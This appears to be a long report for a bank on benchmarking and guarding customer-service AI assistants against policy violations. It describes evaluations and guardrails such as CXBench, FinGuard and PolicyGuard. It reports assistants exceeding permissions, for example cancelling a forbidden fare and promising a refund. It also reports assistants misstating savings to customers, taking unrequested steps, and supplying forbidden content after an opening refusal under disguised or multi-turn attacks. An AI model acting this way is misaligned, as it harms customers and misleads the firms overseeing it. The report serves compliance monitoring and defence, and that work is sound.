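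Faults in the test itself may account for some of the remaining failures. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, reports that τ-bench still contains tasks that are unsolvable or have no single correct answer. More than sixty entries in OpenRouter's ranking score between 72% and 80%, and scores would cluster like this if faulty tasks limited how high a model could score.

The individual failures are more informative than the ranking. In one task, a passenger asks to cancel a basic fare more than 24 hours after booking, without insurance, which the policy forbids. GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, looked up the booking, cancelled it and promised a $208 refund. In another run of the same task, it refused. In a different task, it made all five requested changes correctly but told the customer they had saved $14,965 when the figure was $23,553. OpenRouter also notes that an assistant that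 refused every request would pass the cancellation task, because the grading program checks the database and looks for exact figures in the messages.

Sierra, which created τ-bench and sells assistants to firms, has built a newer set of tasks, τ-Banking, that is closer to a bank's work. It uses 698 documents on products and internal procedures, and an average task needs information from about 19 of them. According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, the best model passed 25.5% of tasks on the first attempt in March 2026, and a later one passed 37.4%. By the start of December, Qwen3.8 Max had the top score, 51.3%, in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent ranking.

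In March, giving the model the right documents raised the top score only to about 40%, so most failures came from applying the procedures rather than finding them. Sierra found that the weakest models searched once at the start and missed procedures that became relevant when the customer's situation changed. Many models also did what the customer wanted but took an extra step the customer hadn't requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when ordering a replacement card.

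### CXBench: grading the process as well as the result

An assistant can break the rules during a conversation and still leave the database correct. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) measured how often this happens. The benchmark has 120 tasks, 20 each in banking, telecoms, insurance, healthcare, utilities and government benefits, and a language model plays the customer.

In one banking task, a customer reports a payment they did not authorise. Under American law, a bank that wants written confirmation of a spoken report must say so when the customer makes the report, and give the address to send it to. An assistant that leaves out this notice breaks the rule, even if it files the same dispute as an assistant that gives it.

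Each run gets two grades, one for the result and one for the process. To grade the result, a program compares the final records with what the customer needed. To grade the process, code checks requirements such as the order of steps and whether the assistant had permission to use a tool, while a second language model assesses requirements that depend on meaning, such as whether the assistant promised an outcome it could not guarantee. The requirements come from 53 "rule cards", each linking a cited source to the evidence a grader should look for. A run that fails any requirement, however minor, fails on process.

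Seven models attempted each task once, for a total of 840 runs. They reached the right result in 69.3% of runs, but did so while meeting every process requirement in only 13.8% of all runs. Four in five of the runs with the right result therefore broke at least one requirement.

| Model | Right result | Right result and process |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 77.5% | 21.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.2% | 20.8% |
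| GPT-5.4 mini | 61.7% | 15.0% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 70.8% | 15.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 77.5% | 13.3% |
| Qwen3.5 Plus | 70.8% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.5% | 2.5% |

A firm choosing a model by results alone would have seen no difference between GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash and would have ranked GPT-5.4 below both. When process is graded too, GPT-5.4 ranks second. The order is approximate, since only six of the 21 differences between pairs of models were statistically significant. The gap between the pass rate for results alone and the rate for results and process combined also varied by sector. In banking, 94.3% of runs reached the right result, but 5.7% passed on both result and process. Telecoms and utilities had the highest combined rate, at 26.4%.

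Some of the requirements behind these figures come from firms' workflows or the benchmark's own design, so the figures do not mean that assistants break the law in most conversations. For example, one insurance rule requires the assistant to read a summary of the policy before checking the caller's authority to report a claim. Assistants broke this rule in 47 of the 466 runs with the right result and a faulty process, but the cited law does not prescribe that order. Software engineers, not lawyers, reviewed how the team had turned the law into rules. The assistants received policy instructions but not the full marking scheme.

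Scores can also depend heavily on which rules are checked. When the team let GPT-5.4 submit requests itself, rather than leaving that to the surrounding software, its combined score fell from 20.8% to 0.8%. The score rose to 18.3% when they removed the checks on direct submission.

The low scores do not seem to be due to an overly strict judge. Yu and colleagues compared the judge with one human expert on 120 runs they had used to develop it. The judge passed 33 runs and the expert passed 27.

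The models in Huyut's simulated bank committed violations in only about one conversation in ten. Much of the difference probably comes from what each test counts. Huyut's models passed every identity-check case in every version of the software, and the violations counted were mostly actions that were plainly forbidden. In CXBench, the language-model judge alone caught 329 of the 466 faulty processes, and these faults often concerned what the assistant told the customer. The two tests used different models and rules, but together they suggest that assistants omit required information more often than they do something clearly prohibited. Omissions are also harder for a firm to find, because they leave no trace in the customer's account.

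### JourneyBench: two ways to build an assistant

*Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) examines how much the design of the software around a model affects how well the model follows procedure. Its benchmark, JourneyBench, appeared in January and consists of 703 simulated conversations in telecoms, online retail and loan applications. Each procedure is a flowchart. For a loan, the assistant must verify the applicant's identity, check their credit, assess their finances and the risk, and only then decide.

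The coverage score compares the assistant's tool calls with the sequence the flowchart requires. A conversation with a missing, extra or misplaced call scores zero, so an assistant that approves the right loan but skips the risk assessment gets no credit for that conversation. If the sequence is right, the score is the share of details the assistant entered correctly, so a conversation with nine correct details out of ten scores 0.9. The overall score is the average across conversations.

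One assistant design puts the whole procedure in a single prompt as a series of if-then instructions. In another, software tracks the current step, gives the model only that step's instructions and tools, and uses the result to choose the next step. In a comparison of the two, the step-by-step design raised GPT-4o's coverage score from 0.564 to 0.717. GPT-4o mini scored 0.649 with the step-by-step design, higher than GPT-4o with the single prompt.

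Almost all of that gain came from conversations in which a tool failed or the customer lacked a required detail. When neither happened, GPT-4o scored 0.871 with the single prompt and 0.873 with the step-by-step design. When a tool failed, the scores were 0.511 and 0.857, and when the customer lacked a required detail, they were 0.309 and 0.530. Assistants working from a single prompt often continued despite these problems. Models in both designs sometimes copied a sample value from a tool's description, for example entering a credit score of 700 for a customer who had given 720.

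JourneyBench tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3, all models from 2024, so its scores are weak evidence of how often current assistants fail. The benefit of the step-by-step design may also have shrunk. In Huyut's later experiment, 90.5% of cases were correct when the bank's software ran the lookups in advance, against 88.8% when the model chose each step. The effect of the surrounding software depended on the model. One model's results differed by 11.5 percentage points between the best and worst versions of the software, while another's showed no detectable difference, so a firm would have to test the particular combination of model and software it plans to use.

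### Simulated customers and tidy policies

All these tests use invented customers and clean rulebooks, so the results may not apply to a firm's own service. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same assistant on τ-bench's 165 tasks with 451 recruited people and 31 simulators playing the customer. The assistant succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

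People were harder to serve than simulated customers because they wrote less and complained more. Short messages made up 29% of their turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o playing a customer. Simulated customers tended to give every detail at the start and to change course politely when the assistant made a mistake. The human participants were playing a part, with none of their own money at stake, so a real customer facing a missed loan payment may be harder still to serve. Researchers have begun to simulate distress. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) gives its customers emotions, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded in all three attempts on only 38% of its banking tasks, although the difficulty of the tasks may partly explain the low rate.

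Zhou and colleagues also asked the participants whether the assistant had succeeded. Participants said it had succeeded in 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench marked as failures, and had failed or only partly succeeded in a third of the runs that τ-bench marked as passes. These judgements don't show whether the assistant complied with policy, since a customer may be delighted with a refund that the policy forbids.

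Real policies are less orderly than the ones in benchmarks. A bank's help pages may contradict its internal manual, and experienced staff know unwritten exceptions. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) had AI models build a customer-service assistant from the sort of records a business keeps, with a simulated client to consult. The models searched the records superficially and asked the client almost nothing. An assistant built this way could follow its instructions perfectly and still depart from the firm's policy.

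Tests and live service also differ in difficulty. Benchmark writers choose difficult cases, while many of a bank's customers want only a balance or the opening hours. The violation rate across all live conversations could therefore be far below the benchmark rate, even if the assistant handled difficult cases no better than it did in the tests.

### Published figures from live services

Court cases and news reports describe individual failures but don't count the conversations that went well, so they can't show how often assistants fail. GOV.UK Chat is one of the few assistants whose operator has published accuracy figures. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked roughly 26,000 questions. Accuracy rose from 76% in the first measurement to 90% in the latest, and the assistant answered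 88% of the questions within its scope.

Subject experts and automated tools assessed GOV.UK Chat's answers and rated one as accurate only if it met all the standards for published government content. Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists criteria that include whether an answer keeps strictly to the retrieved pages and whether its facts are correct. Many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question, so the 10% figure for inaccurate answers is closer to a rate of wrong or incomplete answers than to a violation rate. The figure also dates from before 26 March 2026, when the assistant became available to all users of the government's app, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026).

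The assistant may be less accurate on some subjects than its average suggests. In May 2026 the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG), which works on behalf of taxpayers who cannot afford advice, put common tax questions to the live assistant. LITRG's *New GOV.UK chatbot* describes some results as encouraging and others as showing limitations. According to the magazine Tax Adviser, the group's smaller test found lower reliability on tax than the official 90%. In one answer, the assistant said that a person with a £33,000 pension would not have to repay their winter fuel payment. That depends on the person's total taxable income, which may include more than the pension. The assistant later referred to the guidance, but a reader who stopped at the opening statement could be misled.

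Companies publish less about how often their assistants depart from policy. Balaji and colleagues report that their step-by-step design handles more than 6,000 calls a day for clients, but they give no violation rate for those calls. Their simulated conversations scored 84% on a checklist that clients use for quality reviews, a score that Balaji and colleagues describe as comparable to live results. The checklist covers empathy, clarity and similar qualities, along with whether the assistant resolved the request, so a polite conversation that skipped a required notice could still score well.

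A survey by Sinch, which sells communications software, found that 74% of firms had rolled back or shut down at least one customer-facing assistant, as reported in TechRadar's *The most advanced organizations aren't failing less, they're seeing failures sooner*. This is a share of firms, not of conversations, so a firm that withdrew an assistant after one data leak counts the same as one that did so after thousands of wrong answers. Sinch surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries, according to the University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, and exposure of customer data was the most common trigger. The figure rose to 81% among firms with the most mature governance, perhaps because they were looking harder for failures.

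## Turning policy and regulation into checks

A bank has to measure how often its own assistant breaks the rules, because it can't infer this from violation rates in other organisations' services. It must first decide exactly what a reviewer or a program should look for. A usable check is a question about one conversation that two people with the same record would usually answer the same way. An instruction to treat customers in difficulty with forbearance is too general to serve as a check, because it doesn't specify which replies are acceptable.

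### From a written duty to a check

Writing a check starts with finding the requirement, copying its wording and noting the policy paragraph or rule number it came from. One sentence often contains several requirements. The bank's policy requires the assistant to mention the support options and to offer a hand-off, and an assistant may do only one of these. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026), a paper about in-car assistants, splits such sentences into rules with one condition and one remedy each. In its example, turning on the air conditioning should close any window that is more than 20% open. The finished rule specifies the threshold, the command that closes the window and where to read the window positions.

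The next step is to state when the requirement applies, which policies often leave out. Liu, Hu and colleagues point out in *Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) that "do not give medical advice" does not define which questions trigger the ban. They record each rule as a trigger, a scope (the part of the reply it governs) and an effect, such as prohibiting something or referring the customer elsewhere. If the bank's trigger were the word "redundant", the check would miss a customer who wrote "they let me go on Friday".

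The bank then names the evidence that would show whether the assistant complied, some of which never appears in the conversation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* describes actions that look normal and have the user's approval but break policy because of facts hidden from the model. If a customer asks the assistant to email a loan statement to "my accountant", only the bank's records show whether the accountant has authority to receive it. *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025) leaves rules that depend on such facts out of its tests. A bank still has to monitor compliance with them, so it has to add the missing records to the log.

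The next step is to choose a method. A fixed rule is ordinary code that always gives the same answer for the same record. It suits dates, amounts, permissions and the order of events. Judgement by a person or an AI judge (a language model that grades finished conversations) suits questions about what a customer would understand from a reply. *From Alignment to Access Control*, a summary of IBM research, observes that some policies have no deterministic check, while others need guarantees that a probabilistic method can't provide. Some requirements need both methods, and CXBench's rule cards, by Yu and colleagues, record which one applies to each part.

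Finally, the bank sets a severity based on how much a violation could harm the customer and whether the bank could undo that harm. In the checks below, a critical violation goes to a member of staff the same day. A serious one counts towards the monthly violation rate and may lead the bank to contact the customer, while a minor one only counts towards the rate.

### Three checks for the bank

| | Order of events | Wording | Vulnerability |
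|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Security policy | Policy on customers in difficulty; credit rules on forbearance | Policy on vulnerable customers; Consumer Duty |
| Requirement | Confirm identity before changing a payment date | Name the payment pause and the period of reduced payments | Respond to signs of vulnerability and offer specialist help |
| Applies when | The bank's software changes a payment date at the assistant's request | The customer says they can't pay, or may not be able to | The customer mentions, even indirectly, a problem that makes harm more likely |
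| Evidence | Timed log entries for the identity check and the change | The assistant's messages after the customer says so | The customer's messages, the next two replies and the hand-off log |
| Passes if | The same customer passed an identity check in the previous 30 minutes | The customer would know that both options exist | A reply acknowledges the problem and offers the specialist team, and any accepted hand-off reaches it |
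| Method | Fixed rule | Judgement of meaning | Judgement of meaning, with a fixed rule for the hand-off |
| Severity | Critical | Serious | Serious, or critical if the customer may be in danger or unable to afford essentials |
| Owner | Head of fraud prevention | Head of lending policy | Head of customer support |

A program checks the order of events by comparing two timestamps in the log. The check has a narrow trigger to avoid false alarms. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) used a language model to turn written policies into mechanical rules. The model converted "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool, including the two that looked up the user's identity. A monitoring check with the same fault would flag every conversation in which the assistant verified a customer. The bank chose the 30-minute limit itself, for cases where a customer passes the identity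 check and then leaves the chat open on a shared computer.

The check on wording needs a person or an AI judge to read for meaning. A keyword search would wrongly fail "We can put your payments on hold for a couple of months, or lower them for a while", which offers both options without using the policy's terms for them. It would also wrongly pass "I can't discuss payment pauses or reduced payments here", which contains both terms but refuses to discuss either option.

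Vulnerability is harder to check because the customer may not ask for help. If the customer who lost their job adds, "I'll manage, just not sleeping much", and the assistant replies only about the late fee, the conversation fails. The reviewer has to look for such signs in the customer's own messages, because checking only conversations that the assistant marked as involving a vulnerable customer would miss everyone the assistant overlooked. According to Linklaters' *FCA shares AI themes and launches AI test service*, the FCA has named as good practice an AI tool that reviews call recordings for mentions of possible vulnerability. A bank could search its chat transcripts in the same way. The reviewer's instructions should include examples of remarks that only resemble signs of vulnerability, such as a customer's joke that the fee "nearly killed me".

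Several checks often apply to one conversation. In 1,000 labelled cases from live chatbots, Liu and colleagues found that 47.6% involved more than one policy, and that errors were about three times as common in those cases. They therefore write a "handling contract" for each test question, listing what the reply must include and what it must avoid. For the job-loss conversation, the reply would have to include both support options and the offer of a hand-off. It could not promise that the bank will grant a pause or claim that a missed payment can't affect a credit record.

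The contract made automatic grading much more accurate. On 200 replies that people had also labelled, an AI judge given the contract matched the human verdict on 80.5% and caught 69.6% of the errors. The same judge given the full set of policies matched on 56.5% and caught 26.1% of the errors. A bank that pastes its whole manual into a judge's instructions may therefore miss most violations.

Language models can draft checks as well as apply them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026), one model writes the formal rules and a second assesses whether they preserve the intent of the original text. The drafts still need mechanical tests. Yu, Kim and Choi started with 79 candidate rules for an airline and 53 for a retailer, but kept only 10 and 5. Many of the others named real tools but could not work, for example because they depended on information that the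 tool never receives. The team also replayed rules over recorded conversations and found that one draft would have blocked 95.9% of the tool calls it governed in conversations that had ended correctly. A bank can run the same test on past transcripts, since a check that flags nearly every good conversation is probably wrong.

### FinGuard: from regulations to a detector

A bank can write dozens of checks by hand, but financial regulation runs to thousands of documents. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba Cloud and Soochow University automated much of the work of writing checks. They began with 3,120 public documents from China's main financial regulators.

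A large language model, Qwen3.5-397B, extracted specific points from each document, such as prohibited conduct and examples of violations. Software grouped points with similar meanings, and the model summarised the groups as categories. Three senior financial experts then separated overlapping categories and added some that the software had missed. The resulting taxonomy has 11 categories and 35 subcategories. "Consumer rights violations", for instance, covers misleading marketing, forced bundling and fees, improper debt collection and discriminatory service.

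To create training data, the team expanded a short list of keywords for each subcategory into 4,722 keywords. A model used these to write questions that people seeking help with a violation might ask. It rewrote many of the questions to hide their purpose, then wrote a lawful counterpart to each one so that a detector could not rely on alarming words alone. For example, "How to fabricate financial statements" became "How to identify fabricated financial statements". A range of models answered the questions, including four whose safety training developers had removed. Other models labelled the answers by majority vote. After filtering, the dataset contained 111,293 questions and about 1.45 million answers.

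Three financial experts confirmed or corrected the pipeline's labels for 1,050 question-and-answer pairs that the team had held back for a benchmark. The experts initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs on which they still disagreed, leaving 1,020. Seeing the pipeline's labels may have made them agree more often than they would have otherwise.

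FinGuard is a fairly small model, Qwen3-8B, further trained in two stages. The first stage used the labelled examples. In the second, the model both wrote new questions and classified them, with the highest reward for writing questions that it classified correctly about half the time.

The table gives F1 scores out of 100. F1 combines sensitivity and precision (the share of flags that are correct), and is high only when both are high.

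| Model | Type | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinGuard | Financial detector | 90.2 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | General model | 78.7 | 64.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | General model | 74.3 | 64.1 |
| PolyGuard | Safety filter | 52.5 | 46.1 |
| Qwen3Guard (strict setting) | Safety filter | 35.5 | 73.5 |
| LlamaGuard 3 | Safety filter | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| NemoGuard | Safety filter | 17.0 | 29.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | General model | 16.7 | 22.9 |

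A bank that relies on a general safety filter to find regulatory violations will therefore miss many of them. The size of FinGuard's lead is less certain because the filters used their own instructions, which concern general harms, while FinGuard and the general models received the financial taxonomy. FinGuard was also trained on data from the same pipeline as the benchmark, so the test questions resembled its training material.

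A separate test used ten policy documents from sources new to FinGuard. FinGuard's F1 score on questions about consumer rights rose from 68.4 to 93.6 after it was adapted to those documents without human-labelled examples. All 100 test questions were violations, so these scores correspond to 52 caught before the adaptation and 88 after. For the same reason, the test could not show whether false alarms also increased.

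The project is based entirely on Chinese regulation, Chinese-language conversations and the rules in force when the team collected them. A British bank could copy the method but would need a new taxonomy. Several of the categories, such as bribery and the misuse of company seals, have little to do with answering customers.

The definition of a violation is a larger obstacle. Under the experts' instructions, an answer is unsafe if it provides guidance, methods or encouragement for breaking financial rules. A reply that correctly states the late fee but omits the payment pause would therefore count as safe. Only 2.9% of the benchmark, about 30 pairs, combined an innocent question with an unsafe answer, although innocent questions make up most of a bank's conversations.

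### What resists the treatment

FinGuard's scores on questions also varied by category, from 96.3 for data security to 82.1 for corruption. Dou and colleagues attribute the difference to how clearly the regulations define the conduct, since identifying corruption requires a judgement about intent and context. Lawyers similarly distinguish rules, such as a 21-day deadline, which fix in advance what people must do, from standards, such as "fair" or "reasonable", which leave much of that decision until someone looks at the facts.

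The Consumer Duty consists largely of standards. *FCA highlights insufficient testing and follow ups in accordance with Consumer Duty* (Mortgage Solutions, 2026) reports that the FCA describes it as outcomes-focused rather than prescriptive. To test a standard, a bank has to replace it with narrower requirements, but an assistant can meet them all and still treat a customer unfairly. For example, it might name both support options in the last line of a long reply about fees and debt collection. The bank can partly address this by also asking reviewers an open question, such as whether the customer would know what to do next, and by turning recurring concerns into new checks.

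Transcripts also cover only part of the Duty. The FCA expects firms to monitor all four outcomes (*Outcomes monitoring*, 2026), but a conversation contains little evidence about whether a loan is good value.

Experts disagree even about fairly specific requirements. Varshney and colleagues had two people grade a small sample of difficult conversations and measured their agreement with kappa, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.73 between the two people but only 0.51 between the AI judge and them. Dou and colleagues discarded cases that experts couldn't settle, but a bank still has to resolve such cases for its customers. Someone therefore needs the authority to decide them, and each decision should be added to the check's instructions as an example.

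Company values are often too loose to test. "We put customers first", for example, does not rule out any particular reply. A bank could make this value testable by asking the people who wrote it to describe a conversation that would break it. They might describe an assistant offering a credit card to a customer who has just said they can't pay their loan. The bank can then forbid sales offers after such a message and check for them. If nobody can think of a conversation that would break the value, the bank can't monitor whether the assistant follows it.

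### Testing assistants against an organisation's own policies

Researchers have begun to measure how well models follow a particular organisation's policies, and the results depend heavily on what counts as a failure. For *COMPASS*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) invented organisations in eight sectors, each with lists of what its assistant may and may not do. They wrote 5,920 questions and put them to seven leading models, with the policies in the system prompt. The models handled 97.5% to 99.8% of plainly permitted requests correctly but only 13% to 40% of plainly prohibited ones.

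Varshney and colleagues found almost the opposite for plain requests. They tested 1,100 prohibitions from 300 generated company policies in 30 industries. With the policy in the prompt, six models violated it in 0.2% to 3.9% of replies. The two studies used different models and policies, but much of the gap probably comes from the scoring. Choi and colleagues required a refusal as well as compliance with the policy, while Varshney and colleagues counted only explicit violations. When they also counted borderline replies, the range rose to 1.2% to 12.4%. In a harder test, a model playing the user kept changing its approach over several messages. Failures rose to between 25% and 84%, counting a prohibition as broken if any of five attempts succeeded.

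The failures in COMPASS also show how a bank's checks could miss violations. When prohibited requests were disguised, more than 60% of the failures by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were responses that began with a refusal and then supplied the forbidden content. A check that searched for "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" would have passed them. Checks can also be too strict. When Choi and colleagues had a small model screen requests against the same policies, the assistants handled about 97% of plainly prohibited requests correctly, but their accuracy on permitted requests that looked suspicious fell to between 35% and 38%.

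Both studies mostly tested one policy at a time. Liu and colleagues generated 30 companies with 882 rules and wrote 900 questions that each involved at least two of them. Nine models made errors on 33.1% of these questions, ranging from 15.9% for GPT-5.5 to 49.3% for DeepSeek-V3.2. When the team split the questions into single-rule questions, the five models they retested made errors on only 2.4% to 4.2%. Seven of the nine models struggled most when they had to complete a step, such as verifying the customer, before giving information.

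As with other benchmarks, the team chose questions likely to cause errors. Questions that a model wrote from the raw policies produced errors 4.0% of the time in a smaller comparison, against 31.9% for questions from the full method. The lesson for a bank is to test combinations of rules, because an assistant that passes the wording check and the vulnerability check separately may fail when one customer triggers both.

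All these tests need a written policy, yet much of what an organisation expects of its staff is unwritten. Weller and Barkett (2026), in *Whose Alignment?*, infer these unwritten expectations from past decisions. They estimate how much weight an organisation gave to each fact in a case, do the same for a model, and compare the two sets of weights on a scale from −1 (opposite) to 1 (identical). On 1,000 decisions by the European Court of Human Rights, ten models scored from −0.21 to 0.84.

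Their second study shows the danger of treating past practice as the standard. In a set of 1,000 German credit decisions, the lender had given a customer's sex and marital status about as much weight as their time in employment. The five models tested did not match the lender closely, scoring between −0.25 and 0.06, and a closer match on sex and marital status could have meant more discrimination. A bank that bases its checks on how staff used to treat customers should therefore first compare that treatment with the law.

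### Keeping checks up to date

Each check needs an owner who can decide what the requirement means. The head of lending policy owns the wording check, and an engineer keeps it running. The team that builds the assistant should not set the pass conditions, because loosening them is the easiest way to lower the violation rate.

When a policy or law changes, the bank can use the sources noted for each check to find every check that depends on it. Suppose the bank cuts the longest payment pause it allows from three months to two on 1 March. The help page, the system prompt and any check on the length of the pause must change that day, while conversations from February are still checked against the old version. The bank can do this by storing the version number with each result. Some changes are announced in advance. FOW reported that in June 2026 the FCA said it would publish good and poor practice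 on AI later in the year, so owners could plan a review before the document appeared.

A new version of a check can also make the assistant appear to have changed. If the violation rate rises from 1.0% to 1.6% in the month the bank tightens a check, the bank should run the new version on the previous month's conversations. If the rate for those conversations is 1.5%, most of the rise came from the check.

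Fixed rules can fail without anyone noticing. If engineers rename the log entry for a changed payment date, the order check finds no changes to examine and reports no violations. Running every check daily on one conversation that should pass and one that should fail would reveal the fault.

The owner should also record why the bank chose each severity and pass mark. Finance Magnates' *FCA Points to Account Closures and Affiliate Cuts* reports that some firms in the FCA's July 2026 review had set thresholds for complaints and file reviews but could not explain the basis for them. The FCA also warned that a new tool or checklist does not by itself show that outcomes for customers have improved.

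## Checks that run before an output takes effect

A bank can run some checks while the customer is waiting. A guardrail is an automatic check that can block or change an output before it reaches the customer or takes effect. Unlike a later review, a guardrail can prevent a violation, but it has to run quickly and without information about how the conversation will end.

### One message through a guarded system

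Suppose a customer writes, "I lost my job last week. What happens if I miss a payment, and could you move it to the 28th?" Before the model receives the message, an input check screens it for attempts to override the system prompt, requests outside the assistant's job, and signs that a human should take over at once, such as a mention of suicide. This message passes because it contains none of these.

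The bank's software then retrieves passages about late payments. *SIRIN* (2026) describes a toolkit for detecting unsupported answers, which includes a check on whether the retrieved passages contain enough information to answer the question. If they don't, the assistant can offer a hand-off instead of guessing. In this case they do, so the model drafts a reply. The draft gives the correct late fee, states that a missed payment never affects a credit record, and offers to move the payment.

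The output check finds no support in the passages for the statement about credit records. It also finds that the draft omits both the payment pause and reduced payments. The software returns the draft to the model with both faults listed, and the corrected reply goes to the customer.

The customer agrees to the new payment date, so the model requests the change from the loan system. An action check searches the log for a successful identity check in the past 30 minutes and finds none, so the software blocks the request and prompts the model to verify the customer first. After verifying the customer, the model repeats the request and the payment date changes.

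After each check, the system can release the draft, repair it, refuse to answer or hand the customer over to staff. If a second draft also fails, the bank should probably transfer the customer, because a polite refusal would leave someone who has just lost their job without an answer.

### Filters and classifiers

The simplest guardrail is a keyword filter, which blocks any message containing a listed word or pattern. It takes almost no time and suits fixed patterns, such as a card number in a reply, but it doesn't account for meaning. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which a filter for violent words would block.

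A trained classifier learns from labelled examples and can take context into account. The one in that paper wrongly flagged 4% of harmless prompts in a test built around such alarming words. Results can be far worse on financial language. *Poly-Guard* (2025) tested filters on harmless examples related to the rules of FINRA, the US brokers' regulator. LlamaGuard 2 wrongly flagged 75% of them, LlamaGuard 4 38% and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail 15%. LLM Guard flagged none, but a filter that never flags anything would do the same. These were general safety filters, unlike FinGuard, which its developers trained on financial rules.

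*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes the input and output checks that Uber runs on its customer-facing assistants. A fairly small language model reads one message at a time, along with a description of what the assistant is for, and outputs only "allow" or "block". The team compared ways of writing that description on a benchmark covering four invented assistants. Given a list of forbidden subjects, the model caught 87% of attacks but only 14.5% of out-of-scope requests, since nobody can list everything an assistant shouldn't discuss. Given a list of permitted subjects, which the team revised once after studying the errors, it caught 97% of attacks and 93.5% of out-of-scope requests. With both lists, it caught slightly more, but the share of legitimate messages it blocked rose from 3.6% to 8.2%.

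Pal and colleagues report that, in live service, the system wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of messages and wrongly allows fewer than 2%. But it checks each message without using the earlier conversation, and it does not inspect account actions. A list of permitted subjects would also pass a reply that states the late fee but omits the support options, because late fees are a permitted subject.

### Checks against source documents

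Retrieval gives a model the right passages but does not make it keep to them. *Grounding Probes* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark in which GPT-4 added unsupported content to 9.3% of its answers and weaker models did so in more than half. Current models probably do better, but a bank still needs to know which answers contain such additions.

One method has a second model check the draft for statements that the passages contradict or don't support. Another measures how uncertain the first model was as it wrote. A third, called probing, trains a small classifier on a model's internal activity. A bank can't see the internal activity of a model it rents from a supplier, so *Grounding Probes* runs the finished answer through a separate model and examines that model's activity instead.

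All of these methods test whether the answer matches the documents, not whether it is true. *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (2026) makes this distinction. If the search returned last year's fee table, a reply quoting last year's fee would pass. A fully supported reply that omits the payment pause could also pass, unless a separate check requires the reply to mention it.

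Repair also depends on detection. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), software rewrote only the answers that a detector flagged. The detector missed 203 answers in which human reviewers marked unsupported content, so the software left them unchanged. A firm that reports only how often repair succeeds would overlook these answers.

### Fixed rules on account actions

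Checks on account actions can be more reliable, because a tool call has a fixed format and the bank's records show whether many of its conditions are met. In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) wrote 45 rules for τ²-bench's simulated airline, shop and telecoms company in a language that lets a computer prove the checker applies them correctly. Five Qwen models carried out at least 33 forbidden actions without the checker and none with it.

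People still have to judge whether the rules match the policy, because the proof does not cover this. Yu and colleagues' rule-writing system, NOMOS, reduced the violation rate among account-changing calls from 66.3% to 2.6% for an airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for a retailer. But they found that its rule against changing the flights on a basic fare also blocked some customers from moving to a better cabin on the same flights, which the policy allowed.

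Action rules also miss harm in the wording of a reply. In a separate test of deliberate attacks, Sankar and colleagues found that those aimed at the wording of replies succeeded in 30.2% of guarded customer-service and travel conversations, compared with 41.0% of unguarded ones.

### PolicyGuard: checking each account change against the conversation

Many conditions for an action depend on what the customer and assistant have said. Before an airline assistant books a flight, for example, it may have to offer insurance, summarise the booking and get a clear yes. *POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) classifies 29 of the 43 requirements in τ²-bench's airline policy as dependent on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. A rule applied only to the booking request can't check these.

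PolicyGuard, published in June, puts a second language model, the verifier, between the assistant and any tool that changes an account. Before each change, the verifier reads the whole conversation and the policy, then allows or blocks the request. When it blocks a request, it explains in one to three sentences how to fix the problem, for example by offering insurance and asking for confirmation. Requests that only look up information skip the verifier.

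The team tested two versions. The raw-policy version gives the verifier the full policy text. The checklist version adds a list of requirements that a language model drafted from the policy for the particular tool. The verifier marks each requirement as met or not met, but the policy text takes precedence if it conflicts with the checklist.

The baselines were an assistant without a guard and one with ToolGuard, a set of program-code checks that can't read the conversation. The table shows the share of 50 airline tasks that each assistant completed correctly in all four attempts.

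| Assistant's model | No guard | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard, raw policy | PolicyGuard, checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

With the checklist, all three assistants refused each of the 24 requests that policy forbade, on all four attempts. The checklist's advantage over the raw policy was statistically clear only for GPT-5.4. Gains were small in the other domains. The checklist version raised GPT-5.4's score from 59.6% to 60.5% in retail and from 19.3% to 20.2% in telecoms, while the raw-policy version lowered both scores.

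Kang and colleagues then removed parts of the verifier's input. When the raw-policy version could not read the dialogue, the assistant completed none of its 104 attempts at tasks that required a permitted change, compared with 26% when it could. Giving the verifier only the checklist, without the policy text, raised the share of requests blocked from 44% to 60%. An assistant that reviewed its own requests with the same policy and checklist reached 50%, compared with 58% with a separate verifier.

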